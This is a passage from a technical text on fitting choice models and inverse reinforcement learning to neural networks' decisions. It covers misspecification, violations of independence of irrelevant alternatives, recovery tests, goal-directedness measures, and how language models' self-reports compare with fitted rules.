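The divergence is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they separate. If *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.5, it is 0.37. If *q* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.9, it is 0.51, because the divergence is larger when the fitted model is overconfident than when it is too cautious. In a long record, the average log-likelihood per choice equals a constant, which depends on how random the network's choices are, minus the average divergence over the recorded prompts. The parameters that maximise the likelihood therefore minimise the average divergence.

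Even the closest model in a family can describe a network misleadingly. Suppose a network chooses between two hotel rooms, A and B. One coin toss decides which room is cheaper and another decides which has better reviews, so the same room has both advantages in half of the pairs. Half of the prompts mention a holiday, and for these the network chooses the cheaper room 90% of the time, whatever the reviews. The other half mention a business trip, and for these it chooses the better-reviewed room 90% of the time, whatever the price. An analyst records price and reviews but not the type of trip, and fits a logit model in which each attribute counts as +1 if it favours A and −1 if it favours B.

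| Cheaper room | Better-reviewed room | A chosen, holiday | A chosen, business | A chosen, all prompts | Logit prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| A | B | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| B | A | 10% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| B | B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

When both attributes favour A, the log-odds of A are the sum of the two weights, which must equal ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20. When the attributes conflict, the log-odds are the difference between the weights, which must be zero. Each weight is therefore 1.10.

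This model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events to which it gives a 90% probability happen 90% of the time, and so on. The network never weighs price against reviews in any decision, but an analyst would naturally conclude from the model that it weighs them equally. The model predicts 90% of choices correctly when one room is better on both price and reviews, and 50% when each room is better on one, or 70% overall. The true rule, which uses the type of trip, predicts 90% of choices correctly.

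The logit model exactly matches how often the network picks each room given only price and reviews. It is wrong only as a description of the policy, which depends on the whole prompt. The divergence between the model and the policy is zero in pairs where one room has the advantage on both price and reviews and 0.37 in the others, for an average of 0.18. More data of the same kind would narrow the intervals around 1.10 without revealing this error.

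The estimates also depend on the mixture of prompts. If 80% of the prompts mentioned a holiday, the same network would choose the cheaper room in 74% of conflicting pairs, and the fitted weights would be 1.62 for price and 0.58 for reviews. Two analysts who used different mixtures could therefore report different preferences for the same network.

### How noise absorbs missing structure

In the conflicting pairs, the fitted model gives each option a probability of one half, although the network is 90% consistent in every prompt. The model has no term for the type of trip, so its noise term accounts for the difference between trips. Even if the network followed price or reviews without exception for each type of trip, as it might at temperature zero, the recorded choices in these pairs would still split evenly.

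*On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates the noise from the rest of the behavioural model. In this framework, a person reaches an unobserved decision and then takes an action, which differs from the decision with some fitted probability. That probability covers both real slips and any variation that the theory of the decision leaves unexplained, so a high value may mean that the decision maker is erratic or that the theory is incomplete.

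Small changes in context can affect real language models as strongly as the type of trip does in the made-up example. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, twelve models chose between standard and premium versions of products such as chef's knives. Some prompts framed the purchase as a pleasure, for example a treat after a small reward, and others as a practical necessity. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the purchase was framed as a pleasure. An analyst who pooled these prompts without recording the framing would attribute much of the variation to noise.

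Recording the framing helps only if the choice model includes its effect in the right form. A theory of human choice predicts that people who shop for pleasure give less weight to price and more to quality. The researchers could test this in ten of the language models, using five pairs of framings. Only 26% of the combinations of language model and framing pair showed both shifts, and 12% showed the reverse of both. An analyst who assumed that language models adjust their weights as the theory predicts for people would therefore usually be wrong about at least one attribute.

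Missing information causes similar trouble in sequential decisions. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) consider records, such as medical ones, that omit something the decision maker saw. A doctor's sensible treatment can then look like a mistake, and the inferred rewards may be misleading. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions look optimal. An analyst who reduces a language model's prompt to a few attributes can be misled in the same way.

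### Adding an option

A logit model also assumes that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. The ratio of their probabilities is exp(*V*_A − *V*_B), which involves no other option. Economists call this assumption the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and people's choices often violate it. Suppose travellers divide equally between a car and a red bus, and the operator adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The logit model predicts that each of the three will attract a third of the travellers. More plausibly, half will still drive and the rest will divide between the buses.

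Several studies from 2026 tested this assumption on language models and related systems. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, made 299,463 calls to Jev, an online system that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. In most tests, Jev had to identify what a customer's message was about. The researchers measured the log-odds between the correct label and its strongest rival, then added a third label.

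Every kind of added label shifted the odds. In the two main datasets, the typical shift was 0.20 to 0.52 in log-odds after the researchers removed the variation between identical calls, enough to turn an even chance into 55% to 63%. Labels from an unrelated subject shifted the odds even though they received at most 0.1% of the probability. The shifts grew with the length of the list, reaching about 1.0 when the researchers padded it to 255 options with unrelated labels.

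They also ran a version of the bus test that added a paraphrase of the rival label. The logit model predicts that the correct label's probability will fall from 66% to about 49%, but it fell only to 64%. The paraphrase took most of its probability from the original wording, but it received a third of their combined share, whereas a rule that treats the two wordings as interchangeable would give it half. Jev therefore followed neither that rule nor the logit model.

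The size of the shift in log-odds varies greatly with how a system reads the options. Rajput and colleagues ran the same tests on a system that scores each option separately, and its log-odds shifted by only 0.01 to 0.03. Those of a small language model that read the whole list in one prompt shifted by 0.70 to 1.10. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label also removed the shift, but lowered its accuracy by 8.7 percentage points. An analyst who uses separate questions to make the logit assumption hold may therefore be studying a different policy.

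*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) reports a similar failure in two versions of another decision system. The researchers took the odds between the correct answer and each rival separately, then combined them as a logit model would to predict the probabilities for a longer list. The predicted probability of the correct answer was wrong by 9 to 23 percentage points on average. Survey answers can be unstable too. In an example from *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a language model asked about the importance of family might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Removing the unpopular answer "not at all important" might change these to 75% and 15%, which cuts the odds between them from 12:1 to 5:1.

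These tasks involve labels and survey answers, whereas Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested choices between investments. Twelve language models chose between assets with different expected returns and risks. The researchers then added an asset that had a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others. They scored each comparison as

2 / (1 + *e*^|*D*|),

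where *D* is the change in the log-odds between the original two assets. A score of 1 means no change. The average scores ranged from 0.122 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

A utility function can closely fit a model's choices between pairs even when the model scores poorly on independence. Buchanan and Foster fitted a utility function with a reward for expected return and a penalty for risk. Among the seven models whose internal scores they could read, it fitted Gemma 4 best, explaining 97.7% of the variation in the log-odds between pairs. Yet Gemma 4 had the lowest independence score of all twelve models. An analyst who offers only pairs cannot detect this problem, because it appears only when a third option changes the odds.

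The scores also partly reflect the size of each model's coefficients. One percentage point of expected return shifts Gemma 4's log-odds by 1.48 but Llama's by 0.039. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a change of about 2.7 in log-odds, or 1.8 points of return for Gemma 4. A score of 0.920 corresponds to a change of 0.16, or about 4 points of return for Llama. The conversion is rough because each score is an average over many comparisons. Still, it suggests that Llama's odds looked stable mainly because they responded weakly to everything.

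A more flexible choice model can allow for these effects. The one in *DeepHalo* (2026) gives each option a basic utility, then adds a term for every other option present, a term for every pair of other options, and so on. A decoy effect, in which a clearly worse option makes a better one more attractive, appears as a positive term for the decoy in the better option's utility. The number of possible terms roughly doubles with each option, so the analyst has to decide where to stop. Omitting such effects may help explain why Kireyev's weights, estimated from pairs of hotels, often mispredicted choices from longer lists.

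### Wrong assumptions and inferred rewards

Models of sequential decisions can fit perfectly and still be wrong. If every action has some chance of occurring in every state, some reward function will always produce a softmax policy that matches the observed one exactly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that this reward is well defined even when the decision maker does not plan as the model assumes, but it need not be the decision maker's actual reward. For example, the network that replaces bus engines might do so out of habit, without considering future costs. The planning model would still fit its choices exactly and return the same cost estimates as if the network had planned ahead.

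In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked how far an inferred reward can be from the true one when the analyst makes a small mistake about the decision maker. They measured this distance on a scale from 0, where the two rewards rank every policy in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders.

The effect on the estimated reward depends on which part of the behavioural model is wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) had already shown that a wrong temperature is harmless, because it only multiplies the reward by a positive number. A wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, however small the mistake, can produce a distance of at least 0.5 between the estimated and true rewards. Skalse and Abate describe rewards this far apart as almost unrelated.

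The engine example shows how a small error in the discount factor can have such a large effect. Suppose the network discounts each month by 0.9, but the analyst assumes 0.89. As the previous section explained, the analyst can add a bonus for being in a state and subtract the discounted bonus for the next state without changing the predicted policy. If the bonus for a worn engine is 1,000, the analyst subtracts 890 whenever the engine will be worn next month, which exactly cancels the next bonus at a discount factor of 0.89. At the network's actual factor of 0.9, the next bonus is worth 900, and the remaining 10 outweighs the engine costs of 2 and 4. The inferred reward fits the record perfectly at 0.89, but anyone who maximised it at 0.9 would never replace an engine.

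Few analysts would choose a reward with a bonus of 1,000, and restricting the reward can prevent the problem. For example, with the original normalisation of the engine costs, using a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9 changes the estimates only from 2.0 and 4.0 to 2.1 and 3.9. Skalse and Abate also suggest restricting the possible rewards, but they warn that the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

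Their most general result concerns small errors in the policy itself, whatever the cause. For the usual planning models, two policies can be almost identical even though the rewards behind them are almost opposite, because the decision maker may be nearly indifferent between policies. A network with a very slight preference for low costs behaves almost exactly like one with a very slight preference for high costs, so a small error can lead to inferring the wrong preference. This mistake has little effect on predictions of what the network will do, but it could have a large effect if someone built a second system to maximise the inferred reward.

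These are worst-case results, and some errors are much less serious. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a decision maker whose behaviour matches a reward slightly different from its true one. With enough data, the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the decision maker does. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate, who prove that the standard softmax models are robust to exactly those errors that amount to a small change in the reward. A perfect fit does not show whether an error is of this kind, because for any record of behaviour, some reward has a softmax policy that fits it.

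### Checking a fitted model

To look for missing structure, one can train a flexible predictor, such as a neural network, on the same inputs and choices. If it predicts held-out choices much better than the behavioural model, the model has left something out. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used this approach to study apparent randomness in the choices of 1,392 people who played a game with two slot machines. After four set plays, players had either one free choice or six, and having six gave them more reason to explore.

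A standard logistic model estimated more noise in players' first free choice in long games, where five more choices followed, than in short games. Fitted to each player separately, the model predicted an average of 79.9% of choices in the short games and 73.7% of first free choices in the long ones. Neural networks given each player's identity predicted 81.9% and 75.9%. The standard model had therefore missed some structure, but the gap between short and long games hardly changed. Luo and colleagues conclude that a large part of the extra variability is random.

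A flexible predictor can find only patterns that involve its inputs. In the hotel example, a predictor that receives only price and reviews cannot do better than 70%, so the comparison would suggest that the logit model is complete. The predictor reaches 90% only if it also receives the type of trip or the full prompt.

For a network, the analyst can often find the upper limit on accuracy without training a predictor, which shows how far the behavioural model falls short but not why. Reading the letter probabilities, or sampling answers to the same prompt many times, would show that the network favours one room by 90% to 10% in every prompt. The best possible accuracy is therefore 90%, and the logit model falls 20 points short. At temperature zero, the limit is 100% if the software is deterministic, so every wrong prediction points to structure missing from the model.

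Analysts can also simulate choices from the fitted model and compare them with the recorded choices, but this exposes a failure only if they examine the feature that the model gets wrong. The hotel model would pass if the analyst compared only how often each room was chosen for each combination of price and reviews. Separating holidays from business trips would reveal the failure, because in conflicting pairs the simulated network would take the cheaper room half the time in both. In the bandit study by Wang and colleagues, the fitted model implied that DeepSeek and Gemini would switch after losses much more often than they did.

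Parameter recovery tests the fitting procedure. The analyst picks parameter values, simulates choices with them, fits the model to those choices and checks whether the estimates match the original values. If they do not, the design has too few choices or the wrong ones. But the test assumes that the model is true. If the analyst repeatedly simulated sets of 1,000 choices from the hotel model with both weights set to 1.10, about 95% of the estimates of each weight would be between 0.93 and 1.27. The model would pass the test even though the real network does not follow it.

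Some of a model's parameters may be recoverable when others are not. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) studied a choice model with beliefs about uncertain events, utilities for outcomes, and a sensitivity parameter for how closely choices follow expected utility. Simulations recovered the sensitivity well, but the choices revealed little about the beliefs and utilities, because a change in one could offset a change in the other. Adding choices with known probabilities made the utilities identifiable in principle, but with a realistic number of choices it narrowed their intervals by less than 1%.

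The same model passed a popular test called simulation-based calibration. This test draws parameter values from the analyst's starting assumptions, simulates choices and checks that the fitted intervals contain the true values at the stated rate, such as 90% of the time for a 90% interval. A method that ignored the choices and returned the starting assumptions would also pass. Calibrated intervals can be too wide to be useful, so the analyst also needs to check their width.

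Helzner then fitted the model to choices that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made about insurance claims and gambles with uncertain odds, each at several temperatures. The fits supported an effect of temperature on sensitivity in two of the four combinations of language model and task. Sensitivity was the parameter that simulations had recovered well, so this comparison is more reliable than any claim about the two language models' beliefs would be.

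Model recovery extends the test to rival models. The analyst simulates choices from each model, fits all the models to every simulated record and counts how often the one that generated the record fits best. In the hotel example, one model might weigh price and reviews, while the other follows price on holidays and reviews on business trips. If the record leaves out the type of trip, both models give the same probabilities, so the analyst cannot tell them apart in the simulated records and learns that the real record has the same limit. If the record includes the type of trip, 100 choices generated by the true rule would typically favour that rule over its rival by a factor of about 100 million.

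Successful model recovery shows that the data can distinguish between the candidate models, but not that the candidates include the network's rule, because one model can fit best even when all of them are wrong. Simulated choices are also more regular than a real network's, so a harder test is to train a network to follow a known rule and check whether the method identifies it.

### Goal-directedness as a measure of fit

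If a fitted reward is only the closest member of a family, it helps to know how close it is. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use this closeness to measure how strongly a system appears to pursue a goal. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

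The calculation of maximum-entropy goal-directedness starts with a utility function. For each achievable level of expected utility, it finds the most random policy that achieves that level. In the standard sequential problems, these are softmax policies that differ in a rationality parameter, which acts as an inverse temperature. The calculation then selects the policy that best predicts the system's actions and takes the average log-probability that this policy assigns to those actions. The score is this average minus the average for random guessing, summed over all the decisions.

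MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting softmax policy also gives that move a probability of 80%, so the average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

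A mouse that went away from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19. The rationality parameter can be negative, which corresponds to utilities below chance, so a softmax policy that avoids cheese predicts this mouse equally well. MacDermott and colleagues defend the result, arguing that the score reflects how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. A mouse has to respond to the position of the cheese to miss it consistently. The score therefore shows that the cheese affects the mouse's behaviour, but not whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

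They suggest that anyone who wants to distinguish the two can make the score negative when a policy does worse than random. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different measure, which compares an agent's performance with the best it could do given its abilities. A score of 1 means full use of those abilities, 0 means random performance, and a negative score means worse than random. An agent that measures blocks badly could still score 1 on a tower-building task if it did as well as its poor measurements allowed.

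The maximum-entropy score also depends on which utility function the analyst tries. For the hotel network, a utility that rewards only low price gives a score of 0.08. One that rewards low price and good reviews equally gives 0.18, and one that rewards whichever attribute suits the trip gives 0.37. An analyst who tried only the first two would choose equal weighting, which is also the result maximum likelihood gave.

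When the utility is unknown, the method can search a class of functions for the one with the highest score, but that function may not be the goal that produced the policy. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for an agent crossing a grid towards a goal region, which they enlarged in stages. As the region grew, the policies' scores for the true reward fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of deliberate effort. The highest score in the class stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the region, so a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the true reward did.

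*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no behavioural or internal test can measure goal-directedness objectively. The maximum-entropy score does depend on the analyst's choices, including which outcomes the utility may cover. If the utility may cover the actions themselves, it can reward whatever the system does, like one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations, so every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces.

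## Checking the fitted rule against planted rules and self-reports

Researchers can go beyond recovery tests on simulated choices. They can train a network on choices made with known weights, fit a behavioural model to the network's own new choices, and check whether the fitted weights match the known ones. They can also prompt the network to report which weights it uses. Psychologists can ask people for the same kind of report, but they cannot plant a rule in a person and then test whether a fitted model recovers it.

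### Planting the weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran this test on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 agents, named them after characters and gave each a single kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for the condos. Each agent had a weight for each attribute, drawn at random between −100 and 100, and always chose the option with the higher weighted sum.

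Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for floor area and −40 for ceiling height, and two condos are tied on the other attributes. One condo has more floor area, by half the possible range, and higher ceilings, by three quarters of the range. Its weighted sum is higher by 80 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.75 = 10, so Macbeth chooses it. Because the weights were random, an agent was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and no one could guess which from general knowledge about housing.

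The researchers trained both networks on 50 choices by each agent, or 5,000 in total. The training data never included the weights. Each network then made 50 new decisions for each agent, each in a blank context and at temperature zero, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind these 5,000 choices. The estimated weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 would be no linear relationship.

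The researchers' summary of *Self-Interpretability* mentions similar results from later experiments in which the networks made the choices as themselves, so the characters were not essential.

### What a correlation of 0.84 leaves open

As a rough guide, two weighted sums whose weights correlate at 0.84 pick different options in about 18% of random pairs. The correlation could be below 1 because the network learned the planted weights imperfectly, because the regression misestimated weights the network had learned well, or because the network learned a rule that is not a weighted sum. The correlation alone cannot distinguish these causes.

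The regression also had to handle perfect separation, because the agents never made random errors and the networks answered at temperature zero. According to their appendix, Plunkett and colleagues used a Bayesian regression, which combines the likelihood with a starting assumption about each coefficient. They assumed a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which keeps the estimates finite.

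This assumption affects the size of the coefficients, as does the penalty in Boresta and colleagues' study. The number of choices also affects it. Suppose a network always picks the option that leads by half the range on a single attribute. The most probable coefficient is 0.96 after five such choices and 3.6 after 50, although the network's rule has not changed.

If an agent chooses without errors, its choices reveal only the ratios of its weights, so weights of 80 and −40 produce the same choices as 20 and −10. These unrecoverable differences in size lower the correlation because it pools all 100 agents. If the attribute values are spread evenly over their ranges, the correlation would be roughly 0.95 even for a network that followed the planted weights perfectly. Most of the gap between 0.84 and 1 therefore probably comes from the network's rule and not from the regression.

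To check this, an analyst could run the same regression on the planted agents' own choices and see how closely the estimates match. Counting how often the network and the planted rule choose the same option would measure the network's learning more directly, since it requires no fitted weights.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on Alibaba's Qwen3 models and reduced these problems. The researchers fitted the regression to the network's probabilities for "A" and "B" instead of its answers. They also rescaled each agent's planted and estimated weights so that the largest had a magnitude of 100. For a 32-billion-parameter network, the correlation between planted and estimated weights was 0.82 early in training and 0.92 later, with only 16 decisions per agent. The fitting procedure was the same both times, so the rise suggests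 that the network had not fully learned the weights early on.

### Asking for the planted weights

Plunkett and colleagues also showed each network new pairs of options and asked it to report, on a scale from −100 to 100, how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without stating its choice. They did this ten times per agent, in separate contexts, and averaged the answers. The network could not infer its weights from its past choices, because those choices were not in the prompt.

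The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. By the same rough guide, a rule with weights correlated at 0.54 with the estimated ones would choose differently from the estimated rule in about a third of random pairs. Before training on agents' choices, the networks' reports correlated with the trained networks' estimated weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained networks' reports depended on something learned from those choices.

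The researchers then trained the networks on examples of correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The researchers used the planted weights as the correct answers, rather than the estimated ones, to avoid rewarding the networks for reporting common-sense preferences from before the experiment. Exact reports of the planted weights would have correlated with the estimates at only 0.84 or 0.87, so the trained networks' scores should be compared with those figures rather than with 1.

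The reports also improved for 100 new agents whose preferences the researchers had not planted. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is harder to interpret because there is no planted rule to check the estimates against. General knowledge could also influence both the choices and the reports. Atkinson and colleagues suggest this explains why, in their study, most Qwen3 models' reports matched their choices better than chance before any training on agents.

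A network can choose well without reporting its weights accurately. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter network's estimated weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the estimated weights at only 0.25. The second correlation later rose to 0.83, although Atkinson and colleagues never trained the network to report its weights. Networks with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their estimated weights. The planted weights independently support the estimates in these cases, so it is reasonable to conclude that the reports were wrong.

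Reports and estimates could agree because training gave the network a stored description of how it chooses, separate from the choice process. Morris and Plunkett (2025) point out in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* that such a description could be accurate without depending on that process. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, credit the planted-weights study with strong controls against guessing from the prompt, but note that it leaves this possibility open. A stored description could also become outdated if later training changed the network's choices.

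### Asking which attribute was decisive

Networks in ordinary use have no planted weights to check a fitted rule against. Freedman and Toni compared fitted rules with self-reports for four such networks, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each tested with more and less reasoning before the answer. The networks chose between two drugs, public policies or software products described by four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. Every pair involved a trade-off. The network had to choose an option and name the most important attribute for that choice, for example by answering "B. Safety."

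For each network, reasoning setting and theme, the researchers fitted a logit model on 400 problems and tested it on another 100. They showed each problem in four versions, which varied the order of the attributes and swapped the labels A and B, and sampled three answers to each version. In the fitted model, an attribute's contribution to the choice is its coefficient multiplied by the difference in its levels between the two options. The researchers called the attribute that contributed most towards the predicted option the driver of the choice.

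Suppose the coefficients are 1.2 for efficacy, 0.9 for safety, 0.5 for durability and 0.4 for adherence. Drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy, two levels better on durability and one level worse on safety, and the two are tied on adherence. The contributions are 1.2 for efficacy, 1.0 for durability and −0.9 for safety. They add up to 1.3, so the model gives A a 79% chance of being chosen, and efficacy makes the largest contribution.

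The fitted models were 80.4% accurate on the test problems, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weights all four attributes equally and 63.4% for one that counts which option is better on more attributes. The estimated weights therefore captured real differences in how much the attributes mattered. The attribute that the network named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time, compared with 25% for an attribute picked at random. The match rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano with less reasoning on software problems to 85% for GPT-5-mini with more reasoning on policy problems.

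To test whether the networks were naming attributes arbitrarily, the researchers replaced the drugs' durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the packaging's symmetry or the thickness of the label's border. The networks named the irrelevant attribute in 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, and the fitted models identified it as the driver in 1.1% to 1.6%. This shows that both methods can reject an attribute that obviously should not matter. It is weaker evidence that either method can distinguish between efficacy and safety, which are both sensible reasons to choose a drug.

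Freedman and Toni also asked each network, in a fresh context, to score each attribute difference from 0 to 1 by how decisive it was. The highest-scoring attribute matched the driver 61.3% of the time, about as often as the direct answers did.

### What a mismatch implies

It is tempting to treat the fitted rule as the truth and to count every mismatch as an error in the report. That inference needs several premises:

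- The fitted rule correctly describes how the network made the choice.
- The report and the fitted rule answer the same question.
- The report is stable, so that asking again in a slightly different way would produce much the same answer.
- The mismatch is too large to result from uncertainty in the estimated weights.

A mismatch shows that the report is wrong only if all of these hold. Someone with good reason to trust the report could instead conclude that the fitted rule is wrong. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, makes this point about studies of people. An analyst recovers one version of a person's rule from choices and another from the person's description, and either recovery can fail.

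A known rule can fail such a test. Rakow describes a formula that used seven pieces of information to predict whether a university would offer an applicant a place. When researchers analysed its outputs with the regression they used for human judges, only five of the seven appeared to matter reliably. If the formula had been a person who reported using all seven, the researchers would have concluded that the person had poor self-knowledge.

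The fitted rule may also belong to the wrong family. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or films with nine attributes, then report their weights and how they had combined them. The researchers checked on simulated choices that their fits could identify the right method, then compared a full weighted sum with six simpler methods. Only 40% of participants used the full weighted sum. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, so they probably misjudged how well people understood their own choices. The studies of networks restrict the reports more. If the prompt asked only for five weights or one attribute, a network that followed a lexicographic rule could not report it.

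In Freedman and Toni's main comparison, the fitted rule predicted the wrong option 19.6% of the time. The driver always favours the predicted option, so if the network chose the other option and named an attribute that favoured its choice, the report could not match the driver. These cases could account for up to half of the 39% of reports that did not match.

In many other mismatches, the two largest contributions were nearly equal. In the drug example, a network that named durability instead of efficacy would count as a mismatch, although their contributions were 1.0 and 1.2 and a small error in the coefficients could reverse their order. When the researchers defined the driver by the network's actual choice, the reported driver differed from it in 42.0% of cases in the quarter where the two largest contributions were closest together, and in 11.0% of cases in the quarter where they were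 furthest apart. Two more flexible behavioural models predicted choices about as accurately as the original, yet each identified a different driver from the original in 4% to 7% of cases. The 11% mismatch rate in the clearest cases is therefore better evidence of mistaken reports than the overall rate of 39%.

A network's self-report may also use "most important" in a different sense from the analyst's. Safety might be the most important attribute of a drug in general, but it cannot decide between two equally safe drugs. In three of the eight combinations of network and reasoning setting, networks gave positive decisiveness scores to 87–89% of the attributes on which the options were tied. These scores seem to mix general importance with importance to the particular choice.

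Reports also vary across different versions and samples of the same problem, with two direct answers naming the same attribute 62.4% of the time. Some of this variation is legitimate, since a network that switches from A to B should usually name a different reason. Doctors' reports can also be unreliable. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that included their colleagues'. They were no better at recognising the policies they had stated than the ones researchers had fitted to their decisions. So a doctor's failure to recognise a fitted policy is weak evidence that the policy is wrong.

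Sometimes the fitted rule depends on the self-reports. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), for example, estimates the costs behind triage decisions partly from the probabilities that the network reports.

Randomised attributes provide a firmer standard, because an analyst can measure their average effect on choices without assuming a particular rule. Baig and colleagues randomised hotel attributes and compared their effects with the reasons the networks gave. The two rankings of attributes were similar, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85. A hotel's position in the list and its number of reviews affected the networks' choices, but their stated reasons left these out. The networks also cited the hotel's brand more often than its very small effect justified. The omissions make the reasons incomplete but not necessarily false, since a short reason can leave out a minor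 influence.

### Removing or equalising an attribute

New choices can help settle a disagreement between a fitted rule and a self-report. Freedman and Toni changed one attribute at a time and asked the network to choose again. In one version they deleted the attribute from the prompt, and in the other they set it to "medium" for both options.

The first test used GPT-5-mini on the drug problems. The fitted model ranked efficacy as the most important attribute, followed by safety, durability and adherence. Changing the more important attributes altered more of the network's choices and more of the reasons it gave. The pattern was similar for Ministral-3-14B on software, where the order of the effects matched the order of the fitted weights exactly, and for Qwen3-14B on policy, where two of the lower-ranked attributes changed places.

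The most useful cases are the 314, across the three combinations, in which the self-report and the fitted rule gave different attributes. The table shows how often the network's choice changed in these cases.

| Attribute changed | Deleted from the prompt | Set to "medium" for both options |
|---|---|---|
| The driver according to the fitted rule | 59.2% | 59.6% |
| The attribute the network named | 36.0% | 30.6% |

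The fitted rule was therefore better at identifying attributes whose removal would change the choice. The test does not assume that the fitted weights are correct, because the rule could have failed it. Some of the changes may reflect ordinary variation between answers, but that would not easily explain why removing one attribute had a larger effect than removing the other.

Setting an attribute to "medium" for both options is close to an ordinary test of prediction, since it produces another pair of options of the kind used to fit the model. Deleting the attribute leaves only three in each description, and the network might respond to the missing information, for example by assuming that a drug with no safety rating is unsafe. The two methods gave similar results, which makes this a less likely explanation for the overall difference.

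An attribute can also influence a choice even when equalising it would not change the choice. In the earlier drug example, equalising efficacy reduces A's lead from 1.3 to 0.1, and equalising durability reduces it to 0.3. A network that always took the option with the higher total would still choose A in either case, although both attributes counted in A's favour. Equalising both would leave only B's advantage on safety, and the network would switch to B. Analysts can detect such effects by changing attributes together, or by measuring how much the probability of the choice falls rather than only whether the choice reverses.

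## Whether the fitted rule predicts behaviour after a change

Freedman and Toni's fitted rules predicted most choices between new pairs of drugs, but the researchers had built those pairs the same way as the old ones and placed them in the same prompt. People often need predictions for conditions in which nobody has recorded choices, such as when the prompt describes a different user, a hospital starts to see different patients, or a developer trains the network further.

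Changing only the prompt can shift the estimates substantially. In one version of the hotel study, Reusens and colleagues added three earlier bookings in which the user had taken the more expensive room. The estimated value of club access rose 6.4-fold for Llama 3.3 70B, 8.5-fold for GPT-4o and tenfold for Gemini-3.1-Pro. Estimates could also move in an unexpected direction. One clear example of the user choosing a cheaper room lowered all six estimates for Llama and Gemini but raised five of the six for GPT-4o.

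These shifts are not necessarily faults, since a good travel assistant should spend more for a user who has always spent more. But they show that a weight estimated from one prompt is not a fixed property of the network. If anything is stable here, it is a broader rule that links the user's history to the weights, and an analyst would have to model that rule too. Similarly, Buchanan and Foster leave open whether their estimates of attitudes to investment risk would hold when a network reasons before answering or faces a different economic setting.

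### Why economists ask for stability

Suppose the cost of a new engine rises from 4 to 5 for the network that maintains buses. Its past replacement rate for worn engines, 53%, does not show how it will respond. The single-choice model, which treats replacement as 0.12 cheaper than running a worn engine, adds 1 to the cost of replacement and predicts 29%. The planning model keeps the running cost of 2, re-solves the smoothed Bellman equation with the new replacement cost, and predicts 38%.

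The two predictions differ because the 0.12 includes the future benefit of a fresh engine, and that benefit grows from 2.36 to 2.80 when replacement becomes more expensive. The economist Robert Lucas similarly argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated under one government policy may not hold under another, because people change how they decide.

Economists call a parameter structural if it stays the same under the change they want to study. They can then keep it fixed and recompute behaviour after the change. A parameter may be structural for one change but not for another. For example, the engine costs might stay the same after a price rise but change when the prompt mentions a recent accident.

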